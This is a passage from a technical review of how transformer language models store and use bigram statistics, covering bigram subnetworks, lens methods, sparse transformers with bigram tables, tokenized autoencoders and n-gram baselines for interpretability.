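Across the six groups, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size was a much less reliable guide to whether it was helpful, though it worked well in some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights pointed to the first bytes of Chinese characters.

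Many of the weights have little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by 0.01 nats from the original model's 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, which would mean more than 150 million helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that grouping tokens, for example by language or part of speech, would give a shorter description than one weight for every pair.

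These results support the view that interpreting the weights requires the data, and they extend it to the direct path. In a list of the largest entries of W_U W_E, "utions" would have ranked first for "IN". Distinguishing that pair from a real bigram required either counts from the training text or the full model's predictions on that text.

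## Where do trained language models keep their bigram knowledge?

A zero-layer transformer stores all its bigram knowledge in W_U W_E. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that this product alone is a poor bigram model in larger trained transformers. To reproduce the bigram table closely, the models they tested also needed a small set of weights from their blocks, with the largest share in the first MLP layer. But their method can also build a bigram model from random weights, so it is hard to tell where a trained model stores what it has learned.

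### Choosing which weights to keep

A bigram subnetwork is a set of a model's weights that gives bigram predictions when all the other weights in the blocks are zero. Chang and Bergen leave the value of every weight as it is and learn only which ones to keep. They give each weight w a number m and replace w with

w × σ(m / T)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Every m starts at zero, so every weight starts at half its value. Each training step divides the temperature T by 1.001. If T starts at 1, it is about 0.007 after 5,000 steps, and even an m of 0.05 then gives a factor of 0.999. The factors therefore end up close to 0 or 1, and rounding them gives the final mask. Training adjusts the numbers m to minimise

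cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the masked model's predictions + λ × (average factor)

With a larger λ, fewer weights remain. The mask is not applied to W_E, W_U or the normalisation. It apparently isn't applied to the blocks' biases either, since the reported number of maskable weights equals the number of entries in the blocks' weight matrices.

Chang and Bergen applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and to GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 large (774 million). They scored each subnetwork by the correlation between its surprisals and those of the bigram table. The best subnetworks scored 0.961 to 0.987, while the full models, which also use earlier tokens, scored 0.58 to 0.74. A high correlation does not guarantee a low loss, because a model whose surprisals were all 1 bit higher than the table's would still have a correlation of 1.

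The correlation levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of model size, and far fewer gave a good match. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million of the 805 million maskable weights, or 0.17%, gave a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 large, 0.7 million weights gave 0.946. These counts exclude the embedding and unembedding matrices, which have about 200 million entries in Pythia 1B.

### The first MLP layer

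At every checkpoint, the first MLP layer contained more of the subnetwork than any other layer, though in Pythia 1B it has only about 4% of the maskable weights. By the end of training, 82% of that model's subnetwork was in MLP layers and 18% in attention layers, which have a third of the maskable weights. Most of the attention weights in the subnetwork belonged to the matrices that determine what a head copies. A bigram model uses only the current token, so it has little need for the matrices that determine where a head attends.

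The architecture offers one reason for the concentration in the first MLP layer. In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding. One could compute its output for every token in advance and add the results to W_E. All later MLP layers receive information from other tokens too. In GPT-2, the first MLP layer also receives the output of the first attention layer.

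Pythia 1B's bigram subnetwork kept improving after the full model's predictions had moved away from bigrams. The subnetwork matched the bigram table best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. After that, a good match took more weights. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could give a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000. They suggest that later training reuses some of these weights for finer predictions.

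To see what the first block does to a token's vector, they recorded the vectors of 128,000 tokens after each block. For each block, they then fitted one linear map from these vectors back to the embeddings and another forward to the final vectors, which are the input to the unembedding. Each map's eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and the angle of an eigenvalue shows how far the map rotates vectors. The angle is 0 degrees for pure stretching and 180 degrees for a reversal. For a large matrix of random numbers, the median angle would be about 90 degrees.

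| Model | Vectors | Median angle to the embeddings | Median angle to the final vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, full model | Before the first block | 0° | 70.5° |
| GPT-2 large, full model | After the first block | 56.2° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | Before the first block | 0° | 68.5° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | After the first block | 47.0° | 34.5° |

The first of GPT-2 large's 36 blocks reduces the angle to the final vectors by about a third. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each layer showed little of this change. The effect was weaker in Pythia 1B's subnetwork.

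*Kronecker Embeddings* reports a related change in a model with 124 million parameters. Tokens with similar forms or meanings were close together in the embedding matrix, but the first two blocks replaced this arrangement with one that reflected which tokens occur together. The paper leaves open whether larger models do the same.

### The embeddings alone

If the trained W_U W_E were a bigram table, a model could make bigram predictions without any weights from its blocks. Chang and Bergen tested this by setting all the maskable weights to zero, which leaves a zero-layer transformer with normalisation. If the biases remain, the blocks still add a vector, but it is the same for every token. The table shows the correlation with bigram surprisals for this and several other versions of three models. The GPT-2 here is a retrained copy of the smallest GPT-2 model.

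| Version of the model | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Best bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Embeddings and unembeddings only | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| The same, with a linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Subnetwork of random blocks, trained embeddings and unembeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Subnetwork of an entirely random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

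A correlation of 0.305 accounts for 9% of the variance in the bigram surprisals, and 0.680 accounts for 46%. Token frequencies could explain part of these correlations, since common tokens tend to have low surprisals under both models. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, the embeddings alone score about the same as the full model. The full model departs from the bigram table because it uses earlier tokens, while the embeddings alone depart from it because they make poor use of the current token.

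The path expansion gives a reason to expect this result, because in a model with layers the direct path only has to supply what the other paths don't. Removing the layers also changes the scale of the direct path's logits, because the final normalisation then divides by the size of the embedding alone. If the logits become four times as large, a token that was 2.7 times as likely as another becomes 55 times as likely. The test therefore measures W_U W_E at a scale it did not have in training.

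In the two models where a linear map raised the correlation above 0.9, the embeddings and unembeddings evidently contain most of the information needed for bigram predictions, but in directions that don't match. The map for GPT-2 small has only about 590,000 entries, far too few to store a large bigram table by itself. Guha likewise concludes that untied models move a token's representation from one space to another, because the two matrices' vectors are at right angles. In Pythia 160M, the linear map left a much larger gap, but Chang and Bergen fitted it by regression to the subnetwork's final vectors. A map trained directly on the cross-entropy might do better.

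GPT-2 is further limited because its tied weights make W_U W_E symmetric. A linear map removes this restriction, which may account for some of the rise from 0.680 to 0.921. But tied weights can't fully explain the low score with embeddings alone, because the untied Pythia models scored even lower on the same test.

In untied models, slow learning in W_E may contribute. Lopardo and colleagues compared the embedding and unembedding vectors of an untied OLMo-1B with their random starting values. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine similarity was still 0.87 for the embeddings but only 0.56 for the unembeddings. W_U can in principle learn bigrams from nearly random embeddings, but it also has to work with everything the layers add.

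The first MLP layer can't hold a more detailed bigram table than a product of rank d, so extra detail can't explain its role in bigram prediction. Leaving positions aside, if a subnetwork ignores earlier tokens, its final vector depends only on the current token. We can therefore compute this vector for each of the V tokens and store the results in a new embedding matrix. This gives a zero-layer transformer with the same W_U, so the same rank limit applies. The MLP layer helps because it lets W_E differ from this new matrix. The embeddings can then supply what the attention layers need, while the MLP layer converts them into vectors suited to predicting the next token.

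All these results come from fully trained models, so they don't show whether W_U W_E was closer to the bigram table early in training, when the whole model predicted bigrams.

### Building a bigram model out of random weights

The last two rows of the table are a problem for the method. When the blocks have random weights but the embeddings and unembeddings are trained, a mask gives almost the same correlation as in the fully trained model. The random blocks contain no bigram knowledge, so the mask must be creating the necessary function from the available weights.

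A small example shows how selection alone can do this. Suppose a neuron needs weights that sum to 1.4, and the available random weights are 0.7, −1.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Keeping only the last two gives 1.4. If the sum should be −0.5 instead, keeping only the first two works. Twenty random weights have about a million subsets, and a model has many millions of weights. Even a sparse mask contains a lot of information. Specifying which 1.4 million of Pythia 1B's 805 million weights to keep takes about 15 million bits.

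The concentration in the first MLP layer is also weaker evidence of where bigram knowledge is stored than it looks. The masks were concentrated in that layer even at step 0, when the whole model was random and had learned nothing. Chang and Bergen suggest that this may result from the architecture combined with next-token training, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers.

The comparison in the table is limited because its masks had no penalty on the number of weights they kept, and such masks usually keep about half. A trained model might still need far fewer weights than a random one to reach the same correlation. At a fixed number of weights, Chang and Bergen found lower correlations in the untrained model, but its embeddings were also random. A fairer comparison would penalise the number of weights and give both models the same trained embeddings.

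### Removing the subnetwork

Removing these weights gives better evidence that trained models use them. When Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork to zero, the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text rose sharply, although the subnetworks of Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large make up less than 0.2% of the maskable weights. In a sample continuation, GPT-2 large then produced only line breaks. Removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each layer barely changed the loss.

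This shows that the weights matter, but not that their function is to store bigrams. Removing weights with only that function should ideally leave a model that still uses earlier tokens and lacks only the bigram statistics. A model that repeats a single token has lost much more. Damage to the first layer gives every later layer inputs unlike those in training, which could ruin the predictions whatever the removed weights did. The random subnetworks also matched the bigram subnetworks only in size and location. If the masks tend to pick large weights, removing equally large weights from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

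Chang and Bergen also trained masks to imitate the full model instead of the bigram table. When these masks had to be very sparse, the subnetworks correlated more with the bigram table than with the full model. Bigram prediction is evidently an efficient use of a small number of weights. In Pythia 1B, the imitation subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance given the number of weights in each part of the model. In the other models, the overlap was 4 to 13 times the chance level.

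They take this overlap as a sign that the bigram subnetworks are not arbitrary. But both kinds of mask select from the same weights and produce similar predictions, so we would expect some overlap even if both created a bigram model rather than revealing one the network already had.

### The logit lens

Another way to look for bigram knowledge is to read a prediction from the residual stream partway through the model. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the vector after any block, skipping the remaining blocks. Using it before the first block gives the embeddings-only test above. In GPT-2, the predictions after the first block rarely favour the current token. Some are plausible simple guesses about the next token and others are nonsense. Over later blocks, the predictions gradually approach the model's final prediction.

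*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens is much less useful on some other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the current token in more than half the layers. This is expected where the embedding still dominates the residual stream, because both models have tied weights, which favour repeating the current token. In GPT-Neo, the lens favoured certain tokens at nearly every depth, and the KL divergence between the model's average final prediction and the lens's average prediction was 4 to 5 bits for most layers.

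Lopardo and colleagues applied the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, a set of trained linear maps each with a constant vector, to OLMo-1B. The tuned lens gives much better predictions than the logit lens, but it raises the same doubt as the masks, because it can find a bigram prediction that the model itself never makes at that point. In two of Chang and Bergen's models, a linear map between the embeddings and the unembedding was enough for a correlation above 0.9, although no block had processed the tokens. Chang and Bergen consider the logit lens too weak a test and the tuned lens perhaps too strong, and they don't claim that models make intermediate bigram predictions.

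*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used tuned lenses and found that the ten most frequent tokens dominated the top predictions in early layers. This could reflect either token frequencies or bigrams, because a very common token such as "the" or a comma is also the most likely token to come after many others. The lens's constant vector could also produce frequency-based predictions without using the current token.

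In larger models, the first block may not put the vectors in a form that the unembedding can use. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear maps with an added constant for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In two models with 32 billion parameters, these maps recovered the final top token early on, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last phase. The early vectors therefore contained information about the next token, but not in the directions that W_U uses.

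### Bigram knowledge in later layers

Other studies have found bigram-like behaviour well beyond the first layer. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined individual neurons in the MLP layers of OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Some neurons were active almost only for one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the residual stream, and applying the unembedding to that vector shows which next tokens the neuron promotes. A neuron that detected "weather", for example, promoted "patterns" and "conditions".

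The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors. Each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together covered more than 10,000 because different layers mostly detected different tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* describes the neurons as spread across all layers, but Voita and colleagues searched mainly the lower half of the network. They still found detectors far beyond the first layer.

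More than 80% of the detectors also lowered the score of the token they detected. This makes sense in a model with tied weights such as OPT, whose direct path, W_U W_E, tends to favour repeating the current token. The detectors would then be correcting that tendency as well as adding information about the next token.

Chen and colleagues used their jet expansions to read bigrams from the direct path and from paths through a single MLP layer. In OLMo-7B, the path through one early MLP layer promoted the ending "-ing". In Llama-2-7B, two MLP layers at quite different depths promoted it. To check these roles, they removed individual layers, and the corresponding logits fell.

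They also followed the highest-scoring bigrams through the training of OLMo-7B. These began as random combinations such as "ICUirling", but by the end they included "its own", "make sure" and "at least". The set of top bigrams kept approaching its final form long after the loss had almost stopped falling. These sensible top bigrams are consistent with Chang and Bergen's low correlations, because a path's scores can be accurate for its top thousand pairs but inaccurate for the billions of others.

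In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) offer an explanation for why MLP layers learn bigrams before attention layers do. In their artificial task, a trigger token is followed half the time by a generic token, which is the same in every sequence, and half the time by a token specific to the sequence. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the generic token first. When they removed its second MLP layer, the model gave the sequence-specific token a probability of about 0.98.

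An analysis of the first training step in a simplified model explains this order. An MLP layer works on the current token alone, so every example of the trigger gives it a clear signal. At the start of training, an attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. The attention layer needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the vocabulary size, while the MLP layer needs far fewer. The experiment can't show whether the direct path would have learned the pair even faster, because the embedding and unembedding matrices stayed at their random starting values.

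The researchers then replaced MLP weights in Pythia 1B with low-rank approximations. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. Earlier work had found this kind of truncation most helpful in relatively deep layers. Since "in the" is a common bigram, deep MLP layers may store some bigrams too. But by that depth, the residual stream also contains information about "Madrid" and "located", so the support for "the" may not come only from "in".

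A model could store bigram knowledge in several layers even if the subnetwork found by training a mask lies mostly in the first layer. If two layers both promote "conditions" after "weather", a penalty on every weight the mask keeps favors dropping one of them. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that other weights could also recreate the bigram predictions. One could look for such duplicates by excluding this subnetwork and training a second mask on the remaining weights, with a random model as a control.

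## How do researchers use bigram predictions as a baseline?

A bigram baseline shows how much of a model's behaviour needs only the current token, wherever the model stores its bigram knowledge. If a large transformer and a bigram table both give "Obama" a probability of 0.9 after "Barack", an account of the transformer's attention heads can add little to the explanation of that prediction. Such an account deserves credit only for explaining the predictions that the baseline gets wrong.

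### Setting up the comparison

The baseline has to use the same tokeniser and training text as the model under study. One way to proceed is as follows.

1. Count how often each token follows each other token in the training text. If the training program cuts the text into pieces, count after the cutting, as Nguyen does, because the model never sees a pair that a cut separates.
2. Smooth the counts. Choose the amount of smoothing that gives the lowest loss on text outside the training set, because a badly smoothed table makes the layers look more useful than they are.
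3. Train a zero-layer transformer of the same width on the same text.
4. Train a copy of the full model in which each token can attend only to itself.
5. Run everything on the same new text and record the surprisal of every token.

| Models compared | What the difference in loss measures |
|---|---|
| Token frequencies and bigram table | The value of the current token |
| Bigram table and zero-layer transformer | Mainly the cost of a narrow width and incomplete training |
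| Zero-layer transformer and restricted copy | What the blocks add without earlier tokens |
| Restricted copy and full model | What the earlier tokens add |

The third difference should be small in an untied model without position information, because both models have the same rank limit. It can be larger with tied weights, which restrict the zero-layer transformer more.

Nguyen trained a restricted copy of this kind on TinyStories and compared its predictions with the counted bigram table for all of the roughly 22,800 distinct tokens in the stories. The two sets of predictions were closer for tokens that occurred more often. The model fitted rare tokens poorly, which Nguyen attributes to a failure of optimisation. For rare tokens, a trained model therefore can't be substituted for a counted table as a baseline, or the reverse.

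Comparing the losses token by token shows where the layers matter. Suppose the surprisals at two positions, in bits, are as follows.

| Next token | Token frequencies | Zero-layer transformer | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama" after "Barack" | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "were" after "the keys on the old table" | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

In both cases, the full model predicts much better than token frequencies alone. For "Obama", the current token accounts for 14.8 of the 14.9 bits saved. For "were", it accounts for only 0.9 of 7.0 bits, so "were" is the prediction that needs an explanation involving earlier tokens.

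### A bigram table inside a sparse transformer

Researchers can also build the baseline into the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wanted each behaviour to depend on a small set of connected parts, called a circuit, that a person could trace.

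Their models have one dense component, a V by V matrix B. When a is the current token, the model adds column a of B to the logits:

logits = W_U x_L + B t

where x_L is the final vector after normalisation. The sparse weights then don't have to store bigram frequencies.

Those weights would be poorly suited to making bigram predictions. Most of the models have a width of 2,048, and the vocabulary also has 2,048 tokens. At a density of one in 1,000, W_E and W_U each have about 4,200 nonzero entries, or two per token. If these are spread evenly, the direct path can change the logits of only about four next tokens for each current token.

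The bigram table B has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million. A model with eight blocks of standard proportions would have only about 400,000 nonzero weights at this density, so the table would be about ten times as large as the rest of the model. Adding the table improved the loss in an ablation. Gao and colleagues also expect it to free attention and MLP capacity for other uses, but the lower loss is weak evidence of that, because 4.2 million extra dense weights could help in other ways.

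They describe the entries of B as prior log probabilities of bigrams. However, B is trained together with the other weights, so, like the direct path, it only has to learn what the other paths don't supply. For an exact bigram baseline, one would set B to the logarithms of the smoothed bigram probabilities and keep it fixed while training the rest of the model.

The table cannot solve most of the tasks that the researchers used to find circuits. In one task, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the opening mark, so the current token is the same and B adds the same numbers to the logits in both. Any model that makes the same prediction in both versions has an average loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which requires information from earlier tokens. The circuit for this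 task uses two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that detects an opening mark and one that distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head in the circuit copies the kind to the current position.

The baseline can also show that a task doesn't test what it seems to. In another of the 20 tasks, the model predicts whether a colon comes next, which depends on whether the statement is an "else" or an "elif". If the prompt ends with that word, a bigram table can solve the task.

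The same design is impractical for large models because B takes too much storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000, B would have 16.4 billion entries and take up 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training with Adam would require storing two more numbers per entry, and most entries would be for token pairs that never occur in the training text. Computation is not an obstacle, because the model reads only one column per token.

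### Does the circuit match the model?

To isolate a circuit, Gao and colleagues fix all other parts of the model at their average values over the training data, then refit the scale and offset of the logits, a correction the original model doesn't have. They acknowledge that stricter tests exist and that their circuits are not fully faithful to the model's computation. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

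A loss far below 0.69 nats on the quotation task proves that the circuit uses earlier tokens, but not that the full model uses them in the same way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test to identify such positions. In a good test, restoring the weight only at the identified positions undoes at least three quarters of the change in loss, and restoring it only at the other positions undoes at most a quarter. In the model from OpenAI, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a test that worked reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

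The study sampled weights only from MLP layers, so it doesn't cover the bigram table B. Yet most of the tests check a single token, for example whether it is a digit. If a weight changes the logits by the same amount whenever a certain token is the current one, B could make the same change. The tests can't show whether a weight does this, because they describe when it matters, not how it changes the prediction.

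Researchers can apply the logic of the bigram baseline to a single weight by comparing a description that uses only the current token with one that uses the context. For one weight from the quotation circuit, the best test scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. A random test can be expected to score at most 0.5, so describing this weight clearly requires more than the current token.

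### Token lookups in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a larger model's internal vectors. For each vector, it adds up a few learned directions, called features, from a set of thousands. Researchers use these features to study what the larger model represents, but many features may mostly indicate the current token.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a public set of autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model. They estimate that 35 to 45% of the features mostly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common bigrams. Their "bigrams" consist of the current token and the one before it, so only the single-token figure corresponds to what a zero-layer transformer can use. They attribute the pattern to common tokens dominating the training data and to the fact that, even deep in the model, a vector remains similar to the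 one the model computes for the current token alone.

They therefore gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one vector per token:

rebuilt vector = active features + constant + lookup vector of the current token

The table starts with the vector that the model computes for each token when only a start marker precedes it. It has V × d entries, far fewer than V × V. The features then only have to supply the information that the current token doesn't.

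In the eighth layer of GPT-2, the new autoencoders rebuilt vectors as well as ordinary ones did, with about 25% fewer active features. Across several layers, they matched the final quality of ordinary autoencoders six to ten times as fast. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the vectors at layer 12 with rebuilt ones raised the loss by 4.5% with the lookup table and by 7.6% without it. At layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%. The Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to complete their training.

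The features also seemed more complex to human raters, but Dooms and Wilhelm scored only 20 features from each autoencoder and advise caution. A feature that responds to a single token is not necessarily an artefact, since later layers may need the current token's identity. The lookup table keeps this information but separates it from the features.

### Comparing models without any text

Chen and colleagues use jet expansions to get bigram scores from a model's weights, so they can compare two versions of a model without running either on text. When they compared Llama-2-7B with versions fine-tuned on code, the bigrams that gained most included programming terms such as "kwargs" and "getters".

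Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was further trained on human feedback. The score on a standard toxicity benchmark fell from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability of bigrams from a list of toxic terms fell by only 2%, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. When given the most explicit prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. They conclude that the chat model retains toxic knowledge and that the training mostly hides it.

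The prompts are better evidence for this conclusion than the bigram scores. The scores come only from the direct path, so other paths could suppress a toxic continuation in every context without changing them. The scores are also a poor guide to a large model's bigram predictions.

### Longer n-grams as stronger baselines

A prediction that differs from the bigram table may still follow a simple rule with two or three tokens of context. Researchers can check this with Nguyen's n-gram rules, described earlier for TinyStories. On Wikipedia, the bigram table matched the top prediction of a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters only 24.3% of the time. The closest rule with up to seven tokens of context matched it 65% of the time, or 68% with a different measure of closeness. The bigram table matched a smaller model, with 160 million parameters, slightly more often, at 25.9%.

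Nguyen calls these rules descriptions rather than explanations, because researchers have to see the transformer's prediction before they can choose the closest rule. With an explanation, they could tell in advance which rule applies.

Researchers can learn more from the comparison by training the same model several times. Nguyen trained five transformers that differed only in the order of their training data. When all five made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually came close to them, even for rare contexts, but no single rule could match all five when they disagreed. Researchers who find a departure from the baseline can therefore check whether a second training run departs from it in the same way before they look for a mechanism.

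A model's loss on short contexts can also reveal overfitting. Nguyen trained a large model on TinyStories until its loss on new stories began to rise. On the training stories, the loss kept falling when the model could see the full context, but eventually rose when it could see only the last two to seven tokens. The model was apparently memorising long passages and getting worse at using simpler statistics. Researchers could therefore track the short-context loss to decide when to stop training, without setting aside any text for validation.

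### Lookup tables in large models

Some recent architectures store n-gram information in separate tables for efficiency rather than interpretability. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, argues that transformers waste their early layers on rebuilding fixed phrases and names. Its module, Engram, looks up vectors for the last two and the last three tokens, so it uses more context than a zero-layer transformer.

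A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 quadrillion triples, so a complete table is impossible. Engram instead uses hash functions, fixed formulas that assign each pair or triple to a row in a much smaller table. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. To reduce the resulting interference, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length and joins the results. It then multiplies the retrieved information by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how well that information fits the current vector in the residual stream. *Memory Grafting* (2026) builds on the same method.

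Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP units for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens, but one had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables instead of MLP units. Its loss on new text was 1.622 nats, compared with 1.634 for the model without the tables. The vectors after its fifth layer were most similar to those after about the twelfth layer of the other model, which fits the idea that the tables replace some of the computation in early layers.

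In smaller models, a single module worked best at the second layer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gate needs one round of attention to detect whether the retrieved information fits. Although the retrieved vectors depend only on the last few tokens, the gate depends on the whole context, which makes Engram harder to subtract as a baseline than the table B.

### Objections to the baseline

A bigram baseline depends on the tokeniser. If "Linux" is one token, the bigram table can use the whole word to predict what follows. If the tokeniser splits it into "L", "in" and "ux", the table can use only "ux". The baseline therefore measures how well a model can predict from its current token alone. This is the right quantity for a study of one model, because tokens are the model's input. When researchers compare models with different tokenisers, the baselines use different amounts of text, even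 if the losses are in bits per byte. An additional baseline that uses the same number of preceding characters for every model would avoid this.

Spelling variants also affect bigram counts. Most tokenisers treat "Apple" with and without a preceding space as unrelated tokens. Engram merges such variants, along with those that differ in capitalisation, which reduces its 128,000-token vocabulary by 23%. Merging them in a bigram table would give better estimates for rare tokens but discard information that the model has, such as capital letters, which help predict whether a name follows.

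A more serious objection is that a model can agree with the bigram table and still compute its prediction from context. In an article about US presidents, a transformer might predict "Obama" after "Barack" partly because of the topic. The baseline shows only that the context isn't needed for that prediction. To find out whether the model uses the context, researchers have to intervene, such as by changing the earlier tokens while keeping the current one. If the edited article introduces a "Barack Smith" and the prediction changes to "Smith", the model does use the context.

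Removing the earlier tokens is simpler but less reliable. Nguyen points out that only the first token of a training sequence appears without others before it, so a transformer gets little training in predicting from one token. On TinyStories, the full model's predictions from a single token were much further from the bigram table than those of the restricted copy. Researchers can also start from a bigram subnetwork and add weights to see which ones let the model use context, but the mask may have created a bigram model that the full network doesn't use.
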